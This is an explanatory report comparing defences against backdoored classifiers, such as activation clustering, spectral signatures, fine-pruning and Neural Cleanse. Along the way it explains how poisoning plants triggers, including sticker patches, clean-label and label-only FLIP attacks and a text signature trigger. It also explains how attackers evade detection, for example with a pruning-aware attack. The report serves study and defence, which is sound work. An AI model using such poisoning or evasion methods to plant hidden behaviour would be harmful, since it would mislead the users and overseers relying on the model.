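# Black-box, label-free backdoor defences compared with anomaly detection such as activation clustering

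## Backdoors and what a defender can use

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Attackers plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, controlling the training run, or changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This report covers two kinds of defence. Anomaly detection searches for examples, inputs or models that differ statistically from the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which applies anomaly detection to the training set. Input purification alters every input to disable any trigger it may contain while preserving the content, as in *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019).

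The usual illustration of a backdoor is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs, and a dataset of 8,612 images. They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the detector on the altered dataset. They did this separately with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Depending on the sticker, the detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The attack also worked on a real sign. When the researchers stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

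This requires no change to the training procedure. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error between the model's predictions and the labels it receives. For ordinary signs, shape and lettering are enough to predict the label. The poisoned copies have the shape and lettering of a stop sign but the label of a speed limit, and the sticker distinguishes them from ordinary stop signs. Weights that fit both groups must therefore let the sticker override shape and lettering.

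That rule leaves traces inside the network. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, its activations. Gu and colleagues write the activations of layer *i* as *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ₋₁ holds the previous layer's activations, *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are values fixed by training, and φ is a simple non-linear function. In the last convolutional layer of the backdoored sign detectors, three groups of neurons had high activations when, and only when, the sticker was in the image.

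Ordinary testing misses these backdoors because the test images carry no stickers. On clean images, the detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy, while the backdoored ones averaged 89.3% with the yellow square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower. A buyer who accepts any model above an agreed accuracy would probably have accepted at least two of the three. Testing with the trigger would reveal the backdoor, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) stress in their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*.

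Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of signs with the trigger.

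### What different defenders hold

A defender's options against a backdoor depend on how they obtained the model. In the survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) sort the cases by whether an outside party supplied the data, the training platform or the whole model. When the outside party supplies more, an attacker can do more and the defender has fewer options.

A company that trains its own model on data it did not check, such as web photographs labelled by crowd workers, has the training set, the labels and the model's weights. It can also record the activations for every training example. If some examples look wrong, the company can delete them and retrain. In this case, the attacker has tampered only with the data.

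A user who downloads a finished model has white-box access, meaning they have the weights and can compute activations and gradients for any input. Gradients measure how strongly an output responds to small changes in the input or the weights. The user does not have the training set, and the attacker may have run the entire training process.

A client who pays a cloud provider to train a model is in much the same position. The client still has the dataset it uploaded, but cannot know that the provider trained only on that dataset. For this reason, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) rule out activation clustering for such clients in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*. Some attacks do not change any dataset. For example, Gao and colleagues describe attackers who flip bits of the weights in a server's memory after the model is deployed.

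The customer of an online service has the least access of any defender. Under black-box access, the customer sends an input and reads the output, which may be a probability for every class or, in the "hard label" case, only the name of the predicted class. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender with no model parameters, no training data and no knowledge of whether a given image carries a trigger. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) also restricts the defender to the model's predictions, but its method sends extra queries to check whether altering the image changes the predicted class. The customer still controls the input, and can blur, shrink or repaint an image before sending it.

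Li and colleagues point out that defences built for black-box access also work for a defender with more access, but not the reverse. A company with the training set can put a query-only purifier in front of its own model, but a customer of a service cannot cluster activations that the service never reveals.

### Four questions to ask of any defence

Descriptions such as "black-box" or "label-free" settle less than they seem to, because each covers one requirement and leaves the others open. The comparison between anomaly detection and input purification turns on four questions:

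- What access to the model does the method need?
- What data does it need?
- Whose labels does it rely on?
- What comes out at the end?

Defence methods are either white-box or black-box, depending on the access they require, and the hard-label case is the strictest form of black-box access. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) make the same distinction in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*.

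The hidden requirements of a defence tend to concern data. A method may need the suspect training set itself, or a trusted clean set, which is data known to be free of triggers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 32 defences, lists the inputs each one takes, and most take some clean data. Clean data is easy to obtain for a company with a quality-control team, but hard for a user who downloaded a model precisely because data was scarce. A defence can also depend on trusted models. Yu and colleagues use no clean samples from the task, but they assume that a separate image-tagging model has not been compromised, and they rely on a pretrained image generator to restore the picture.

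A defence's output determines whether it is useful in a given application. Some methods flag suspicious training examples, which the owner must then remove before retraining the model. Others reject suspicious inputs while the model is running, repair the model's weights, or return a corrected answer for the triggered input. A face-recognition door can reject an input and call a guard, but a car approaching a junction needs a timely decision about the sign even if someone has put a sticker on it. Doan and colleagues argue for purification for this reason.

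A defence that processes every input doesn't have to decide which ones are suspicious, but Guo and colleagues note that it must avoid degrading the clean ones. They also note that anything placed in front of a working model must be fast. Speed matters less when cleaning a training set, which can take hours without any user noticing.

### Assigned labels and ground-truth labels

The question about labels causes the most confusion because the literature uses "label" for both the assigned label, which is whatever label an example has in the data as received, and the ground-truth label, which a trusted person has checked. For a stop sign with a sticker on it in the poisoned dataset, the assigned label is "speed limit" and the ground-truth label is "stop".

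Even Gu and colleagues' *BadNets* uses "ground truth label" for the false assigned label that the attacker chooses for each triggered image. Its experiments on handwritten digits also measure error on triggered images against those false labels. An error of 0.09% therefore means that the attack almost always succeeded, although a reader who took "ground truth" literally would conclude that it almost always failed.

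The claim that a defence needs no labelled data is ambiguous in the same way. Activation clustering uses the assigned labels but no verified ones. Februus builds its defence from clean, unlabelled images and assumes a correctly labelled test set only for checking the model's performance. Other methods for finished models need a small number of examples with ground-truth labels, which are harder to get for medical scans than for traffic signs.

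*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies FLIP, an attack that changes only the training labels and leaves every image untouched. The attacker first trains models on an ordinary poisoned dataset, with triggers in the images, and records how their weights develop. The attacker then searches for label changes on the clean images that would make a new model's weights develop in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, changing 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels produced a model that classified 99.7% of triggered images from the attacked class as the attacker's chosen class. The defender in this study has only the images and their assigned labels. Checking the images for triggers would find none, and a method that takes the assigned labels as true would rely on some that the attacker had altered.

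### Kinds of trigger

Defences often rest on an assumption about what a trigger looks like, so the main kinds matter for everything that follows.

A local patch, such as the Post-it, changes a small region strongly. A whole-image pattern changes nearly every pixel a little, by blending in faint noise or a second picture, or by warping the image too slightly for people to notice. In Dey and Islam's 1,024-pixel images, the patch alters 9 pixels by up to 199 of 255 brightness steps, while the wave pattern alters 951 pixels by at most 6 steps. A method that finds and covers a suspicious region can work against the patch but not against the wave pattern, which is spread over almost the whole image.

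A sample-specific trigger differs from one input to the next, so recovering it from one image does not give a defender the trigger for the others. A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. For example, a sticker might make a model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on a warning sign. Gao and colleagues observe that most attacks and defences concern triggers that work on inputs from any class.

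In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, the class that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, so their labels are correct. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines these attacks as ones in which every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human. An inspector who searches for mislabelled images, such as stop signs labelled "speed limit", will not find the poisoned ones. The attack is also harder to carry out, because the model can learn these images from their ordinary content and ignore the trigger. Attackers often distort the images first to make that content less reliable for classification. According to *NT-ML* (2025), clean-label attacks are generally stealthier than attacks with false labels but succeed less often.

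These kinds overlap. The attack known as SIG, for example, combines a faint whole-image wave with clean labels.

### Three measures and why one is not enough

Three metrics measure how well a defence works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Accuracy on triggered inputs is the share that the model assigns to their true class.

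A defence can lower the attack success rate without restoring accuracy on triggered inputs. For example, a triggered stop sign may be classified as a warning sign, which is neither the attacker's target nor the correct class. Wu and colleagues note that the two rates add up to at most 1, and that the gap between their sum and 1 measures how far a defence falls short of restoring the right answer. This gap tended to grow with the number of classes in their experiments, which makes sense because more classes mean more possible wrong answers.

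Miah and Bi report a case where a defence stopped the attack but left most triggered images misclassified. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with SIG and defended it with ShrinkPad, an older method that shrinks each image and pads the border. The defence cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 0.1%, but only 36.1% of triggered images received their true class, and the remaining 63.8% went to other wrong classes. Clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 74.2%. On a set of German traffic signs, the same defence reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0% because it broke the classifier, which then classified only 3.8% of triggered signs and 8.6% of clean signs correctly.

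Combined scores can hide how many triggered images a defence still misclassifies. Wu and colleagues use one called the defence effectiveness rate, which is the drop in attack success rate minus the drop in clean accuracy, plus 1, all divided by 2. The CIFAR-10 figures above give (0.998 − 0.124 + 1) / 2 = 0.937 out of a possible 1, even though the defence leaves almost two thirds of triggered images misclassified. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the drop in attack success with the gain in accuracy on triggered inputs. On the same figures it is about 0.62.

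The attack success rate also depends on which images are counted. Researchers usually exclude images that truly belong to the target class, because otherwise a perfect classifier without a backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10% on a test set with ten equally large classes. Even with this exclusion, a model without a backdoor can have a rate above zero. Dey and Islam trained models on correct labels only and measured how many triggered images were assigned to the target class through ordinary mistakes. The rate was 0.1% for trucks misread as deer and 6.1% for dogs misread as cats. A defended model with an attack success rate of 6% would therefore match a model without a backdoor on dogs and cats, but the same rate on trucks and deer would mean that part of the backdoor had survived.

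## 2018: clustering activations to find poisoned training data

A company that trains a model on unchecked data can search that data for poison if it can tell poisoned examples from clean ones. Defences from 2017 relied on a trusted clean set, which for handwritten digits meant between 10,000 and 60,000 verified images. In 2018 Chen and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, proposed activation clustering, which they described as the first method to find backdoor poison without any trusted data. In *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, IBM Research announced the method at the Black Hat USA security conference as part of an open-source library of attacks and defences.

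The method assumes that the attacker can alter some training examples and their labels but cannot control the training run or the finished model.

### The algorithm

A backdoored sign detector labels both an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". The first label depends on features of speed-limit signs, while the second depends on features of stop signs together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues therefore expected poisoned and clean examples of a class to have clearly different activations, which is called the separability assumption.

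The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
3. Sort the examples by class.
4. Within each class, compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
5. Split each class into two groups with k-means clustering.
6. Test whether one of the two groups is poison.

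Chen and colleagues use only the last hidden layer because early layers respond to simple features that have little to do with poison. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, detection improved when they left out the earlier layers.

They describe sorting the examples by label, but their pseudocode sorts them by the class that the network predicts. In practice the two groupings should be nearly the same, because a network with a working backdoor predicts the attacker's label for the poisoned examples.

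The activations are compressed because a layer can produce a very large number of them, and distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, with near and far points ending up at similar distances. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which describes each example by a few components that are as statistically independent as possible. It worked better than the more common principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Using six, ten or fourteen components gave roughly equal results.

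K-means with *k* = 2 starts by placing two centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best in speed and accuracy.

### How well the groups separate

Chen and colleagues measured the separation by accuracy, the share of examples that the method sorts correctly into poisoned and clean, and by the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags:

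F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy alone can mislead here. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, a method that flags nothing has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero.

In the MNIST experiments, the researchers inverted a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of some images and labelled each altered digit as the next one up, so an altered 3 was labelled 4 and an altered 9 was labelled 0. With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean data with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. Results were nearly identical with 15% and 33% of the data poisoned.

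Clustering the raw pixels in the same way, without a network, reached only 58.6% accuracy and an F1 of 15.8% at 10% poison. Among images labelled 1, the F1 was 0.07%, so the two clusters were almost unrelated to the poison. Pixel clustering can split a class by any visible difference in the handwriting, whereas the last layer of a trained network mostly reflects differences that affect the label. At 33% poison, pixel clustering improved to 90.8% accuracy and an F1 of 86.4%, still well below activation clustering.

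Chen and colleagues also used LISA, a dataset of US traffic signs taken from driving videos. They merged the signs into five classes and repeated Gu and colleagues' Post-it attack. Activation clustering found all the poisoned images with no false alarms, both when they made up 15% of the target class and when they made up 33%. They did not test the defence at lower rates because the attack itself failed at 10% or less.

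The third dataset was film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The researchers added a trigger, the signature "-travelerthehorse", to the end of positive reviews and labelled those reviews negative. The method again reached 100% on both measures, with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

A class can also contain natural subgroups, and k-means might separate those instead of the poison. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 6s, or with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. The F1 stayed above 99.6%. They also poisoned the warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with stop and speed limit signs, and the method again separated the poison perfectly.

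They attribute this to the network having to learn the differences between classes but not the differences within one. When they plotted the activations for the merged class, the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another because they all had the same label in training.

### Deciding whether a class is poisoned

K-means splits every class into two groups, whether or not the class contains poison. Even when it separates poisoned examples from clean ones perfectly, the defender still has to determine which classes are poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for this.

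In **reclassification**, the defender trains a new model without the suspicious group and then uses it to classify that group. The new model has not learned the backdoor, so it should assign most poisoned examples to the class they came from, while most clean examples should receive their assigned label. Let *l* be the number of examples that receive their assigned label, and *p* the number that receive the most common other class. The defender treats the group as poisoned if *l* / *p* is below a threshold, which is 1 by default.

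Clean classes tended to split into two groups of similar size, while poisoned classes split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. A defender who believes an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class can therefore flag any group smaller than that share. This relative size test is fast because it requires no further training.

**Silhouette score.** This score measures how well two groups fit the data. For an example *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b*(*i*) its average distance to the members of the other group. Its silhouette value is

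*s*(*i*) = (*b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)) / max(*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*))

and the score for a class is the average over its examples. Values range from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that an example sits firmly within its own group, and a value near 0 means that it lies on the border. A high score suggests that the class really consists of two groups, in which case the smaller one counts as poison. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no clean data to calibrate it.

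They ran all three tests on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. Six of the classes are enough to show how the tests differ.

| Class | Smaller group, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | *l* / *p*, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digits 7 to 9, merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
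| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

The silhouette test fails on the warning-sign class, which scores 0.09 both when 30% of it is poisoned and when none of it is, so no threshold can tell the two versions apart. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than their clean versions. Among the other classes, a threshold of 0.10 flags three clean ones that score 0.11, and a threshold of 0.15 misses the poisoned speed limits and the poisoned 2s. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a rival defence, reports silhouette scores from 0.08 to 0.14 for both clean and poisoned classes. In its experiments, a threshold of 0.10 caught more than half of the poisoned classes but also flagged around half of the clean ones.

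The size test does better on these classes, but it gets all ten right only with a cut-off between 29% and 30%, a range that a defender could not have known in advance. Clean images of the digit 4 split 30/70, so a cut-off of 35% would flag them as poisoned, along with the clean version of the merged class. A cut-off of 25% would clear both but miss the poisoned warning signs, whose smaller group holds 29%.

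Reclassification separated the poisoned classes from the clean ones by a wide margin. The highest ratio for a poisoned class is 0.13 and the lowest for a clean class is 3.54, with the default threshold of 1 in between. Some of the ratios do not match the rounded percentages beside them in the paper, but none of the mismatches would move a class across the threshold. Chen and colleagues concluded that reclassification was the best automatic test. It requires training another model, and it assumes that the poisoned images have false labels. In a clean-label attack, a new model could give the poisoned images their assigned label, and the test would miss them.

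Later users have often chosen the test that needs less computation. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned training data, compares it with a version of activation clustering that flags the smaller of the two groups. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, the current version of IBM's implementation, checks the groups' sizes or the distance between them, and offers reclassification as a further check on suspicious groups. A poor result for "activation clustering" in a later paper may therefore reflect the size test rather than the method its inventors recommended.

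*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested the size rule with a cut-off of 35%. Whether poison stays below such a cut-off depends on the original size of the target class. If that class makes up a share *q* of the dataset, and the attacker moves a further share *p* of the dataset into it, poison makes up *p* / (*q* + *p*) of the enlarged class.

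CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so *q* is 0.10. If 5% of the dataset is poisoned, the poisoned images make up 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%, of the target class, which is just under the cut-off. The method caught 96.0% of them. If 10% is poisoned, they make up half of the target class. The method then flagged no images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the poisoned images correctly before the cut-off suppressed the result. A cut-off of 50% would not help, because the smaller of two groups never exceeds half, so every class would look poisoned.

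The same rule worked well on a set of chest X-rays with two classes. The target class was larger to begin with, so when 10% of the dataset was poisoned, poisoned images made up only 28% of that class. The method flagged at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run, with no false alarms. It was less reliable on clean CIFAR-10 data, where two of the five runs flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images and the other three flagged none. The runs differed only in their random seed.

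### Checking the groups and repairing the model

Before deleting data, a defender may want to see what the method has flagged. For images, Chen and colleagues build a mosaic from small copies of the images in each group, or average them into a single picture. The mosaic of poisoned images labelled as speed limits shows stop signs with Post-it notes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) gives a similar example for images labelled 5, where one of the two groups contains 4s with a small dot in the corner.

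For text, they list the most prominent words in each group. The negative reviews split into groups of 4,798 and 479. Typical words in the larger group included "bad" and "dull", while the smaller group had "good", "fun" and the trigger itself. One review in the smaller group called a film the best indie of the year. This kind of inspection can expose the trigger as well as the poisoned examples, but only if a person can see the trigger.

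The simplest repair is to delete the poisoned data and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues also tried a faster method on MNIST. They relabelled the poisoned images with the class they came from and continued training the backdoored network on those images alone. This took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch, and each epoch was shorter because it used fewer images. On test data that included triggered images, the error for each digit fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

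The class that the new model assigns most often during reclassification is probably the source of the poison, so a defender can use it as the new label. One label is enough if all the poison comes from one class. But the poisoned images in the warning-sign class included both stop signs and speed limit signs, so a defender would have to relabel them individually.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a method that scores individual examples instead of splitting each class in two. It also trains a network on the untrusted data and collects the activations of a late layer for each class. It then finds the direction in which each class's activations vary most. If a small group of poisoned examples lies far from the rest, that direction should point roughly towards it.

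Let *R*(*x*ᵢ) be the activations for example *x*ᵢ, and *R̂* the average over its class. Subtracting the average from every example and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix *M*. Its top right singular vector, *v*, is the direction of greatest variation. Each example receives the outlier score

τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̂*) · *v*)²

which is its squared distance from the class average along *v*. The defender sets an upper bound, ε, on the number of poisoned examples, removes the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores from every class, and trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

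Because the rule applies to every class, it discards a lot of clean data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, each with 5,000 training images. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one class and the defender sets ε to 500, the method removes 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 are clean. The loss did little harm in Tran and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on clean test images stayed near the 92.7% achieved by a network trained on clean data.

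Their triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, and they added either 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class. In their main results, the poisoned networks assigned between 74% and nearly 100% of triggered images to the target class before the defence. After removal and retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one case, it fell from 98.6% to 8.3%, compared with 8.0% for the clean network, whose errors were ordinary mistakes.

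The method worked least well where the attack was weakest. When the attack succeeded on 74.2% of triggered images, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the main results, no poisoned images remained for attacks that succeeded on 97% or more. A plausible reason is that a network that has only partly learned a trigger separates the poisoned images less clearly. The remaining 57 images did little damage, since the attack success rate after retraining was 2.0%.

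Tran and colleagues also state when the separation should work. Suppose that poison makes up a share ε of a class, where ε is below one half, and that the variance within the clean group and within the poisoned group is at most σ² in any direction. If μ_D and μ_W are the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, the condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Under this condition, some threshold along *v* separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side. The averages must be farther apart when there is less poison, about 7.7σ at 10% poison and about 11σ at 5%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the required distance depends on ε because *v* is the direction of greatest variation, and a handful of examples can determine that direction only if they lie far from the rest.

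Measurements on the poisoned networks are consistent with this explanation. When Tran and colleagues added triggered planes to the bird class, the class average, which had a length of about 79, moved by only 6. The top singular value, which measures the variation along *v*, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The method failed when applied to raw pixels, as clustering had on MNIST. But when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with cars, the method removed every poisoned image.

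The limit of one half on ε matters because the score separates the clean and poisoned groups less well as ε approaches it. If the two groups' averages are a distance *d* apart along *v*, the average of the whole class lies ε*d* from the clean group's average and (1 − ε)*d* from the poisoned group's. When one eleventh of the class is poisoned, the squared distance is 100 times larger for the poisoned group than for the clean group. At one third it is 4 times larger, and at one half the two are equal, so the score can no longer be used to tell which group is poisoned.

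Tamang ran spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 at these same three shares, which correspond to poisoning 1%, 5% and 10% of the dataset. AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives. Tamang does not explain the final drop, but the arithmetic of the squared score would produce it. Combining the score with activation clustering did not help at 10%, because the clustering had flagged nothing.

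The removal rule also requires the poisoning rate, which defenders rarely know. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) call it impractical to assume that this rate is known. They tested the method on models that summarise computer code, varying the share of data removed, the number of singular vectors and the model that supplies the activations. The usual settings were suboptimal in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attack succeeded every time after the defence was run with its usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time with better ones.

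Le and colleagues also found that recall, which researchers often use to choose the settings, correlated only weakly with the attack success rate after retraining. Removing most of the poison does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Researchers can check reliably by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, but a real defender cannot.

### What both methods need

Spectral signatures, like activation clustering, use assigned labels and do not need ground-truth labels. In the attacks above, the false labels help detection because a stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit stands out among real speed-limit signs. Not needing ground-truth labels therefore does not distinguish later input-purification methods from activation clustering.

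Both methods need the poisoned training set with its assigned labels, and white-box access to a network trained on it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox likewise requires a classifier, the training inputs and their labels. Tran and colleagues read out the network's internal activations, which a defender with black-box access cannot do, although they describe their starting point as a "black-box neural network".

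Both methods also assume something about how much poison there is. The size test needs a maximum share per class, the silhouette test assumes that poison makes up less than half of a class, and spectral signatures need the bound ε. The toolbox's defaults for spectral signatures, an expected poison share of 33% and a multiplier of 1.5, would mark about half of every class for removal. Reclassification depends less on such an estimate, because it tests how a model trained without the examples in a group classifies them.

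Chen and colleagues considered how an attacker might evade activation clustering. The attacker would have to make poisoned examples produce activations like those of clean examples from the target class, without controlling the network's architecture or training settings. Finely tuned distortions of the training images might achieve this, but the backdoor might not carry over to new images. Distorting each input at the time of the attack would be less convenient than using a sticker. They concluded that "at a first glance, there is no obvious way to circumvent the defense" under the same assumptions, but that further work was warranted.

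IBM Research had been more cautious when it announced the toolbox release, warning that attackers who know about a defence can efficiently bypass it. That caution proved justified. Guo and colleagues report in their survey that k-means separates poisoned data from clean data well when the trigger is easy to see, but much less well when it is subtle.

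## 2018 to 2019: defences that need clean data, and filters that reject inputs

Someone who downloads a finished model, or pays another company to train one, cannot use activation clustering because they never receive the poisoned training examples. They have the model and usually some clean data. Most defences of 2018 and 2019 use that clean data to repair the model or to check each input as it arrives. Two early methods instead alter the input and need only queries to the model.

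### Removing inactive neurons

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their backdoored sign detectors that were active only when a sticker was in the image. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed removing such neurons. They assume the defender has paid an outside company to train the network but has kept a validation set with ground-truth labels that the company never saw.

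The defender runs these clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then remove neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal. The first removals change nothing because these neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Further removals reach neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate drops sharply. The defender stops when clean accuracy falls, because pruning has then reached neurons the network needs to classify clean inputs.

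Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. They tested a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. They train a clean network, remove its inactive neurons, and train the smaller network on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to share neurons with ordinary behaviour. They then put the removed neurons back, adjusted to stay inactive. The defender prunes these neurons and leaves the backdoor intact. On the face recogniser, the attack kept working until pruning had pushed clean accuracy below 23%.

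Liu and colleagues therefore added fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on clean, labelled data. Fine-tuning alone often leaves a backdoor in place because clean inputs do not activate neurons that respond only to the trigger, so training does not change those neurons' weights. Pruning removes those neurons, and fine-tuning can then change the weights of any neurons that the backdoor shares with ordinary inputs. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence.

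| Model and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

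The sign results look worse partly because that attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular one. For that attack, Liu and colleagues measured success as the share of the model's accuracy that the trigger removes, so a 28.8% success rate means the model still classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly.

In these tests, fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and accuracy on signs rose. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on fast graphics processors, whereas training a large network from scratch can take days. However, Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, report that fine-pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their classifier for German traffic signs. In their 2020 review, Gao and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy could be unacceptable, although they note that fine-pruning also works on data other than images, unlike the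 similar methods they discuss.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Fine-pruning alters every model, whether or not it has a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for a backdoor first. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class, then looks for a class whose pattern is abnormally small. Such a pattern suggests a backdoor because an ordinary sign classifier needs a large change before it will label every image a speed limit, while a backdoored one needs a pattern no larger than the trigger.

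A pattern consists of colours Δ and a mask *m*. For each pixel, the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a candidate class *y*, the defender looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over a set of clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's prediction for the altered image, and the error ℓ is small when that prediction is *y*. The size of the pattern, |*m*|, is the sum of the mask's values, so a pattern that fully replaces 16 pixels has a size of 16. The weight λ sets how much a small size matters compared with a low error. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to *y*.

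The search gives one size *s* for each class. To find abnormally small ones, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a class is

|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size is 100 and the MAD is 20, a pattern of size 16 has an index of 2.8. A few very small patterns affect the median much less than they would affect an average.

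Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes without a backdoor, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Repairing those classes as well reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

To repair the model, the defender adds the pattern found by the search to clean images, keeps their true labels and trains the model on them, so that it unlearns the link between the pattern and the target class. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data for most models, added the pattern to a fifth of these images, and trained for one epoch. The success rate of the attacker's real trigger fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage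 points, in the German traffic sign model.

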